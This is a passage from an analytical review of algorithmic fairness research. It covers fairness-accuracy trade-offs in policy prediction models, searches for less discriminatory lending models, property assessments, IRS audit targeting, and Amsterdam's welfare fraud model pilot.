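| Choose a fairer model from those already trained | Often a large loss of precision, and disparities remained in some settings |
| Set group-specific thresholds | Smaller disparities in all four settings, with a negligible loss of precision |

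Constraining the model during training failed because this method equalizes errors at the model's own cutoff between the two predicted outcomes, whereas the agencies select a fixed number of the highest-ranked people. Training a separate model for each group worked in most settings but lost considerable precision in San Jose, where there were fewer than 5,000 properties to learn from. Thresholds also removed disparities left by the other methods, but combining thresholds with those methods was no more accurate than using thresholds alone.

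On the DonorsChoose data, adjusting the best model's thresholds removed the disparity with almost no loss of precision. The trained models that had no disparity without adjustment had little more than half the best model's precision. An analyst who compared only the trained models could therefore mistake the effect of a poor method for an unavoidable trade-off, because the true Pareto frontier was far above the one those models formed.

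Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and aimed to equalize error rates across four racial groups. They trained 1,000 models for each task, using 20 combinations of ordinary and fairness-aware methods.

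Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier studies that compared group-specific thresholds with other fairness methods. Researchers often required the thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the other methods some remaining disparity. They also compared methods built on models of different quality. To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which gives a fairness-aware model new thresholds that maximize accuracy alone.

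As an invented example, suppose a fairness-aware model is right 80% of the time with a five-point gap in error rates, and an ordinary model with adjusted thresholds is right 79% of the time with the same gap. Suppose also that the fairness-aware model reaches 83% once unprocessing removes its constraint, and the ordinary model reaches 82% without one. The fairness-aware model's lead may then come from better risk scores, and adjusting thresholds on those scores might work just as well as the original fairness method.

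For each task, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring its fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to allow different amounts of disparity. At every level of disparity, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing better scores, and suggest extra computation may be one reason, since some take about ten times as long to train.

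Their finding agrees with Wilms and Heitz's proof that the best compromises use group-specific thresholds. It may also partly explain why Kozodoi and colleagues found such large losses from the equalized odds processor. Exact equality can require a lender to make some decisions at random. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of five points made this unnecessary. But the finding is about which method is best, not how much accuracy that method loses. It also applies only to data in tables, and to agencies that are allowed to use group membership when they make decisions.

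Comparisons can favour fairness methods if the ordinary models are poorly tuned. *FairPrep* (2019) reports that an earlier comparison by Friedler and colleagues tuned the settings of the fairness methods but not those of the ordinary models. *FairPrep* also found that accuracy and fairness varied considerably with the random split between training and test data, so a single split is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

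### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Lenders often cannot use group-specific thresholds, but they can choose between models that ignore group membership. When many models are nearly equally accurate, which is called model multiplicity, lenders may be able to choose a fairer one. *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (Islam, Pan and Foulds, 2021) illustrates this with two lines drawn to separate positive from negative cases, each of which misclassifies two people. With one line, both errors fall in the same group, while with the other there is one error in each group, so the second line is fairer and equally accurate.

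Multiplicity has two sources. First, the frontier is often nearly flat close to its most accurate point, because the first swaps reduce accuracy the least. If the accuracy loss grows with the square of the reduction in disparity, and closing a 10-point gap lowers accuracy by 2 points, closing the first 2 points of the gap lowers it by only 0.08 points. Second, data are limited. On a test set of 2,000 people, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so an analyst cannot tell which of many similar models is truly the most accurate.

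*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) reports that fairness varied widely among models at every level of accuracy, although more accurate models tended to be less fair. A designer who looks only at accuracy will tend to pick an unfair model even when a fairer one is almost as accurate. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports that tuning the settings of ordinary models for both accuracy and fairness produced fairer and more accurate models than methods that alter the data. Settings that limit how closely a model fits its training data were especially important.

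Islam and colleagues tuned models that already included a fairness method, so their results do not show what tuning achieves by itself. On each of four public datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks and picked the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods, varying the weight on fairness as well as the ordinary settings, and picked the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the ordinary one. On the COMPAS data used for tuning, many networks trained with a fairness method were at least that accurate. The search was less successful when they varied only the weight on fairness.

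They suggest two explanations for gains in fairness without a loss of accuracy. A fairness penalty may prevent a network from fitting quirks of its training data, or it may move errors from one group to another without changing their number. They conclude that fairness can often be improved somewhat without losing accuracy, but accept that a trade-off generally appears when a high degree of fairness is required. This helps reconcile their results with those of Lamba and colleagues, who lost much more precision when they selected models with little or no disparity.

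Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that lenders compare families of models before tuning any one. They apply the idea to US mortgage records from 2021 and argue that lenders should weigh wider access to credit against harm to minority borrowers, instead of relying on a single fairness metric. Comparing families takes less work than searching extensively within each. But like the 2019 mortgage applications, these records lack repayment outcomes, so they cannot show which family predicts default best.

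### The legal argument from multiplicity

US disparate impact cases challenge policies that harm one group more than another. Plaintiffs can overcome a defence of business need by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives are common because of multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform equally well. If some of these models produce smaller gaps in selection rates, a company that uses one with a large gap has probably overlooked a better option. The argument holds even under the strictest reading of the law, which requires an alternative to be "equally effective", because the company would not have to accept a less accurate model.

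*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) cites a related argument by Black, Koepke and colleagues that companies should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms themselves instead of waiting for a plaintiff to do it. A company is better placed to search because it has the data, which a plaintiff may be unable to obtain, and can compare models before anyone is harmed.

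The strength of this argument depends on how often a search finds a much fairer model, and on whether that model stays fairer when the company applies it to new people.

### An exhaustive search of linear credit models

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a search that can also show when no less discriminatory model exists. It covers all linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of features is high enough. The search looks for the weights that minimise the gap in recall between groups, while keeping overall recall at least as high as the current model's and the false positive rate no higher.

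A solver rules out whole sets of weights at once until it finds the best model or runs out of time. It also reports a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve on those data. If this limit is close to the current model's gap, the company has evidence that no linear model would be much fairer. A nonlinear model or one with other features might still be much fairer.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits across three datasets, two types of current model and three scenarios (normal lending, stricter approval standards and a population with a lower repayment rate). They trained the current model on 60% of each dataset, searched for a replacement on 20% and tested the replacement on the remaining 20%. When the current model was a random forest, they allowed the replacement slightly higher error rates, because a linear model may be unable to match a forest.

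The search found a fairer model in all 18 audits and proved that it was the best linear model in 14 of them. On the test data, the gap was still smaller in 15. The table shows the results for logistic regression under normal lending. The FICO dataset compares people with short and longer credit files, and the other two compare men and women.

| Dataset | Recall gap in search data (points) | Recall gap in test data (points) | Recall in test data | False positive rate in test data |
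|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit files | 13.9 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 48.8% → 47.9% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 57.6% → 79.1% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| US census, high income | 0.9 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 15.9% → 17.2% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The limits on performance usually did not hold on the test data. The replacement's recall and false positive rate were both at least as good as the current model's in only 2 of the 18 audits, or 3 with the small allowance for random forests. In all six German audits, the replacement's false positive rate was 15 to 41 points higher than the current model's. The German search sample contained about 200 people and the models had 56 features, so the solver could easily find weights that suited those people but few others.

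The FICO result is more encouraging. The replacement cut the recall gap by about eight points, while recall fell by 0.9 points and the false positive rate rose by 1.0 point. A lender might consider this a small loss, but a strict court could find the replacement not equally effective.

### Chance, computation and mathematical limits

Searching many models makes this problem worse. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap contains an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points on average. Choosing that model would seem to halve the disparity, but its gap would return to about 10 points on new data. In practice, the apparent reduction is smaller because models trained on the same data usually have overlapping errors.

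A company can protect itself by testing its chosen model on data it did not use in the search. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court usually has no such data, because the plaintiff can look at everything before proposing an alternative. With enough flexibility, a plaintiff can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the company's old data and has no disparity among its recent applicants. The rule could look up the recorded outcome of each past applicant and approve every recent one.

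They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants. A court would have to judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity, partly by considering how complex the alternative is. Which model looks fairer can also depend on the data. A company may find two models equally fair before launch, choose one at random, and later learn from new applicants' data that the other has a smaller disparity. That is a reason to change models, but not to blame the company for its original choice.

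Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search by training 10,000 versions of each model, resampling the training data or changing the random seed each time. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, and evaluated it on another part. The table compares the picked versions with the average version on data from the 1994 census. "Utility" is recall minus a weighted false positive rate.

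| Model and source of variation | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the pick had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

The random forests improved on both measures, but their gap narrowed by no more than a point. The German data have only 1,000 records. No change on them was statistically significant, and the search picked the fairest version about as rarely as a random choice would. The significance tests redraw the models but use the same people each time, so they probably understate the uncertainty about future applicants.

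These results also show why a court should be careful about punishing a company for rejecting a fairer model. Even on the larger dataset, more than 60% of good-faith searches among random forests did not select the version that turned out to be fairest.

Companies may also argue that differences in base rates make equal selection rates incompatible with good performance. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. Let λ be the weight on false positives in the utility measure, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of people with and without the outcome. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the highest utility possible with equal selection rates is

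U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates).

In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, base rates of 60% and 40%, and λ = 1, perfect predictions have a utility of 1 and a selection-rate gap of 20 points. Rejecting 200 of the 600 true cases in group 1 closes the gap and lowers overall recall from 100% to 80%, so U* is 0.8. A realistic model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% has a utility of 0.5. The difference in base rates alone therefore does not prevent the company from doing at least as well as this model with equal selection rates.

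This disproves the general claim that no alternative can exist, but it does not show that a company could find one. The formula covers every possible set of decisions, including ones that require knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also note this limit.

The computation required is a weaker objection to searching for fairer models. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they showed that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find a model close to the least discriminatory one. A court could therefore require an alternative to be better by a meaningful margin. Gillis and colleagues limited each of their searches to one hour on an ordinary processor. For small credit datasets, fresh data to confirm the result is scarcer than computing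 power.

The evidence supports a duty to make a reasonable search for a fairer model more strongly than it supports the claim that a much fairer and equally accurate one almost always exists. Equally accurate models can differ from one another and still all have a large disparity, as the unadjusted models in Johnson County did.

### What public benchmarks can show

Public datasets let other researchers repeat an experiment, and the largest ones are big enough to detect small differences between methods. Public datasets are well suited to testing, for example, whether group-specific thresholds perform as well as a complicated training method, but they are less useful for estimating how much accuracy a particular court, bank or agency would lose.

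Some popular benchmarks have serious faults. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of problems with data collection and measurement. They also avoided the German credit data, which date from 1973 to 1975 and contain coding errors that make it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. Because of these errors, Gillis and colleagues' six audits of the German data, which compare men with women, may not measure a real difference between the sexes.

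Even accurate data may not correspond to a real decision. The 1994 census data on income, for example, involve no programme with a fixed number of places and no payoff from a correct prediction. Gillis and colleagues justify using them on the grounds that some US lenders predict income when an applicant has no credit history. But a disparity in predicted income is only one influence on who gets a loan, and its effect on the lender's profit depends on the rest of the lending process.

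Lamba and colleagues studied four policy problems, and their tests differed from most benchmarks in several ways that affect the loss. They tested models on later years, whereas a random split relies on the future resembling the past. Their Johnson County models used 3,465 features, compared with 30 in Gillis and colleagues' census data. They also measured precision only among the cases each agency had places for, while Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy over everyone. To estimate its own loss, an agency would need to repeat such a test on its own records, with its own number of places and the best unconstrained model it could realistically use.

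## Studies that improve the data or change the predicted outcome

An agency that wants fairer decisions can collect better data or predict a different outcome instead of constraining its model. The theorem that a constraint cannot raise accuracy does not apply to either change. US studies of property assessments and tax audits found that such changes can improve both fairness and performance, mostly in comparison with weak existing systems.

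### Bias, variance and noise

Whether more data will narrow a gap in error rates depends on why a model makes more errors about one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make.
- Bias is the extra error that a type of model makes on average across many training sets, for example because it draws a straight line through a curved pattern. (This is a statistical term that has nothing to do with prejudice.)
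- Variance is the extra error that comes from the accidents of one training set.

With N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups a and b is

|(N_a − N_b) + (B_a − B_b) + (V_a − V_b)|.

More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new features reduce noise. Here is an invented example, in percentage points of error:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
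|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Group B | 14 | 2 | 9 | 25 |

If variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, ten times as many records would lower the errors to 12.3% and 16.9% and narrow the gap from 10 points to 4.6. The 4-point difference in noise would remain however many records the agency collected. Chen and colleagues proved that no model can close a gap in noise without new information or added bias or variance. A constraint that equalized errors on the original data might therefore have to make predictions worse for group A.

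Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 1994 census data, using a random forest to predict who earned over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. With most of the data, the gap was 6 points for false negatives and 8 for false positives. Extending the trend to unlimited data gave gaps of about 4 and 8 points, so more records of the same kind would probably not narrow the gap in false positive rates.

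Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups in which new features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that finer job categories for managers could narrow the gap, but they did not collect the data to test this. They also left label bias out of their analysis, and more data cannot correct labels that are systematically wrong.

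In these terms, minority borrowers' thin credit files are a source of noise, and Dutta and colleagues' theorem describes which new features can reduce that noise.

### Why sparse data make property taxes unfair

US local governments tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an official estimate of what each home would sell for. Assessments are "regressive" if they value cheap homes at a higher share of their price than expensive ones. Under a 1% tax, the owner of a $100,000 home assessed at $120,000 pays 1.2% of its price, while the owner of a $500,000 home assessed at $450,000 pays 0.9%.

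*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness as the absence of regressivity and accuracy as the closeness of assessments to sale prices. Its data cover 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of 3,007 counties. By one of its measures, assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

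Assessments can be regressive without corruption, because buyers know things about a home that assessors do not. When assessors know less about each home, their estimates cluster more closely around the average. Suppose two homes look the same in the county's records, but one has a ruined interior and sells for $200,000, while the other has a new kitchen and sells for $400,000. An assessor who values both at $300,000 overvalues the cheap home by 50% and undervalues the expensive one by 25%.

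The mathematics shows how closely fairness and accuracy are related here. Let s be the logarithm of a home's sale price and ŝ the logarithm of its assessed value. Smith and colleagues measure fairness by the slope β of ŝ − s against s, which is negative when assessments are regressive and zero when they are proportional. Let V stand for variance, E for the mean squared error of ŝ, and M for the difference between the averages of ŝ and s. Two facts follow from the definitions:

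β = cov(ŝ, s)/V(s) − 1

E = V(ŝ) + V(s) + M² − 2cov(ŝ, s)

Together they give

β = [V(ŝ) + V(s) + M² − E] / 2V(s) − 1.

Lower squared error makes assessments fairer, but so does greater variance in the assessments. (When the paper compares two models, its formula reverses the sign of the M² term. This does not affect its argument, which concerns models with the same average prediction.)

If ŝ is the true average of s among homes with the same recorded features, then M = 0 and V(ŝ) = V(s) − E, so β = −E/V(s). Regressivity then equals the share of the variation in prices that the features fail to explain, so adding a feature that reduces this share must improve both accuracy and fairness. Perfect predictions satisfy this definition of fairness, as they do equalized odds.

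A trade-off can occur when assessments become more accurate by becoming less spread out. Suppose V(s) = 1, and an assessor's erratic estimates have a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.6, so β = −0.3. Moving every estimate 30% closer to the average cuts the squared error to 0.51 but also lowers β to −0.51, making the assessments more regressive.

### Results from US counties

Smith and colleagues ran two experiments, training models on each county's earlier sales and testing them on the most recent year.

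| | More property features | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Linear model with three property features | Random forest using current assessments |
| Added information | 1 to 12 more features | Neighbourhood income, education, employment and similar facts |
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| Trade-off | 1 | 9 |

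All the models also used the date of sale. In line with the formula, the Census data helped by spreading assessments out, lowering them for cheap homes and raising them for expensive ones. Assessments also fell on average in neighbourhoods that were more than about 30% Black, although the models' Census data did not include race. These are neighbourhood averages, so they do not show how individual Black homeowners would fare.

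The success rates of 99.9% and 96% apply only to counties where both measures changed significantly. At least one measure showed no significant change in 56% of counties in the first experiment and 85% in the second. The baselines also left plenty of room for improvement. The first was a deliberately sparse model, and the second relied on current assessments. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the frontier.

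The second experiment was supposed to exclude states that cap assessment increases, but its results include counties in New York and Louisiana, which the paper lists as states with caps. Sale prices may also contain label bias. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are valued at up to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere, but they argue that assessments closer to sale prices would still reduce overtaxation in those neighbourhoods.

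Correcting errors through assessment appeals can make a property tax less fair. Suppose a county has two $100,000 homes, both assessed at $120,000, and two $500,000 homes, assessed at $600,000 and $400,000. Every assessment is wrong by 20%, but on average the county values the expensive homes correctly. If the owner of the home assessed at $600,000 appeals and the county lowers the assessment to $500,000, the average error falls to 15%. The expensive homes are now assessed at 90% of their value on average, while the cheap ones are still assessed at 120%.

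Owners of expensive homes have more tax at stake and often more resources to pursue an appeal. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as those of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. Appeals improved accuracy mainly for the owners who filed them, whereas adding new features to the assessment model can correct both overestimates and underestimates for all homes.

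### Predicting the amount of unpaid tax

The hospital algorithm that predicted spending instead of health had the wrong target. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar choice at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The choice is between a classification model, which predicts whether a taxpayer has underreported the tax they owe by more than $200, and a regression model, which predicts the amount underreported.

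Choosing between classification, which predicts whether a taxpayer owes more, and regression, which predicts how much more, changes who gets an audit. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $1,000, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. Classification ranks the first taxpayer higher because that taxpayer is more likely to owe, while regression ranks the second higher because the expected amount is $8,000 rather than $950.

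Black and colleagues' fairness goal is for audit rates to rise with income, as both the frequency and the amount of underreporting do. In 2014, the lowest earners instead faced a higher audit rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. The researchers used about 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which avoids the selective labels problem. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, or about 1.1 million a year.

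| Model | Revenue | Audits that found no substantial underpayment | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, similar to the IRS's historical method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest classifier | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Same, trained for statistical parity | $2.8 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Same, trained for equal recall | $0.7 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
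| Same, trained for equalized odds | $0.5 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
| Same, with audit rates that may not fall as income rises | $3.0 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
| Random forest regression | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest classifier was the best at finding people who had underpaid, but it selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes. Lower earners' mistakes were easier to predict, even though they involved less money. Regression more than tripled the revenue and moved audits towards high earners, and audit rates rose almost steadily with income.

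However, regression was much less accurate than the classifier at identifying taxpayers who had substantially underpaid. The share of audits that found no substantial underpayment rose from 3.5% to 23.3%. That is an increase from about 39,000 people a year to 262,000. An agency that cares about revenue would see gains in both revenue and fairness, but one that cares most about leaving compliant taxpayers alone would see a trade-off.

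The constraints built into training reduced revenue by up to 83% and did not fully equalize the rates they targeted. As in Lamba and colleagues' experiments, the constraints applied to the model's predictions rather than to the small group that the agency would select. Black and colleagues applied the rule that audit rates may not fall as income rises directly to the selection, and this reduced revenue by only about $50 million. Much of the classifiers' apparent loss of revenue from fairness therefore came from the method used to impose it.

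The gain from regression also depends on setting the budget as a number of audits rather than an amount of money. Audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by letter. Black and colleagues estimated that the agency spent about $125 million a year on examiners' time, a quarter of what the regression model's audits would cost. When they selected audits from the top of each model's ranking until that money ran out, regression raised $2.2 billion and the random forest classifier raised $3.7 billion.

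Regression again came out ahead, at $21.1 billion against $19.0 billion, when taxpayers were ranked by expected return per dollar of audit cost, but nearly all the audits then fell on people with lower incomes. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used comprehensive internal accounts in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* and reached a different conclusion about returns. They estimated that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from taxpayers above the 90th income percentile and $5 from those below the median. On those estimates, an agency seeking the highest return would spend more on auditing high earners.

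### Which unpaid tax to look for

The kind of unpaid tax a model predicts affects racial disparities more than the choice between classification and regression does. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The lower figure comes from a calculation that tends to understate the gap, and the higher figure from one that tends to overstate it. They checked both calculations against North Carolina voter records.

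Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The main IRS programme for auditing this group looks for overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate what would happen if the agency looked for all unpaid tax instead, including tax on hidden income, while still auditing 1.45% of claimants. The audit rates below come from the calculation that tends to understate gaps.

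| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, others | Unpaid tax found | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | | |
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| True total unpaid tax (perfect prediction) | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

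The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often claim a child who does not meet the rules. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps support a live-in partner's child generally cannot claim that child unless the couple is married.

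Changing the target reversed the disparity. The audit rate for Black claimants went from 2.6 times to about a quarter of the rate for other claimants, so the new target would fail a test of statistical parity too. The change also involves a trade-off for anyone whose priority is to stop excess credits, because the average excess credit found per audit fell from $5,144 to $2,174, while the average for all unpaid tax rose from $5,952 to $10,164.

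The extra $1.8 billion far exceeds the extra $121 million in costs, but the IRS would need more examiners who can audit businesses. The share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and auditing one costs about $370 instead of $23. With its current staff, the agency would probably have to audit fewer people.

Predicting an amount (regression) instead of a yes-or-no answer (classification) had no consistent effect on the racial gap. Compared with regression, classification produced a higher audit rate for Black claimants relative to others when the target was total unpaid tax, but a lower one when the target was excess credits. The change that made audits fairer by income would therefore not reliably make them fairer by race.

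An agency may be able to narrow the racial gap in audit rates even if it keeps looking for excess credits. If the IRS knew exactly who had claimed too much, the audit rate for Black claimants would be 1.1 percentage points higher than for others, but selection by prediction raised the difference to 1.75 points. One likely reason is missing data. Birth records lack the father's details for 54% of the children Black claimants list, compared with 37% for other claimants, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a father is entitled to claim his child. When Elzayn and colleagues removed six influential features that differed markedly by race and retrained their model, it performed about as well at the current audit rate and the gap was substantially smaller. The IRS's own model is confidential and may respond differently.

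## Evidence from systems in use

The tax studies simulated audits that the IRS never carried out, and most of the other evidence, including the Los Angeles results, also comes from past records. A model in use may assess people unlike those in its training data, and staff can overrule it. The institution also has to decide how much accuracy to give up, while researchers can report the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness without choosing one.

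The best way to measure the loss of accuracy would be to assign people at random to a constrained or an unconstrained model and compare what happens to them. The city of Amsterdam and the US lending company Upstart both gave outsiders unusual access to their models, but neither ran such an experiment. Because they gave this access voluntarily, they may also have taken more care over fairness than organisations that refuse.

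### How Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model

People who apply for welfare in Amsterdam may face an investigation in which officials request their bank statements, summon them to meetings or visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried to target these investigations with a model called Smart Check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from the same reporting project, which also involved MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year.

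The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The label was whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation.

As its fairness criterion, the city chose the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

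| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were worth investigating, and because these base rates differ so much, the measures cannot all be equal across the two groups. The city's criterion is also more lenient than it looks. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of each whole group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still be about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate.

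In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups on the city's criterion. But the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, and the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants widened. The impossibility theorems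 do not imply that every reduction in one disparity increases another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such side effects mathematically guaranteed.

Internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center. The figure does not measure the fairness adjustment's effect on accuracy, because that would require a comparison with the same model before reweighting.

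### What happened in the live pilot

In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city wrote that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city tested these claims in a 2023 pilot, which ran from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a colleague investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

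The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. The disparities also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

Part of the poor performance probably came from the threshold. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all benefit recipients. A threshold chosen using the training data would therefore flag too many recipients. The city could have raised the threshold with or without a fairness adjustment.

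The reversal is harder to explain. The training data contained only people the city had already chosen to investigate, and in Wick and colleagues' simulations, reweighing overcorrected when the data had selection bias. That could explain the new disparity against Dutch applicants, but it doesn't easily explain the one against women, since the city had not adjusted for sex. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them overall. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

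The pilot also lacked a comparison group. The model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Project staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the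 consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch people.

The Amsterdam case gives little support to the idea that fairness reduces accuracy, because the adjusted model lost much of its apparent advantage in both when the population changed. It is better evidence that a fairness result from one dataset may not hold for another.

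### Alternative models for Upstart

Upstart's software approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors, using data that include applicants' education. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, two advocacy organisations, warned that the education data could disadvantage communities of color. The two organisations and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to National Mortgage News (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*).

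The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, and searched for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. Only Black applicants, whom it compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, met this condition. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes a search through combinations of variables and model settings. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. Most candidates were much less accurate or no fairer. The report focuses on two of the rest:

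| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure confidential) | Rises to 0.90 or more |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

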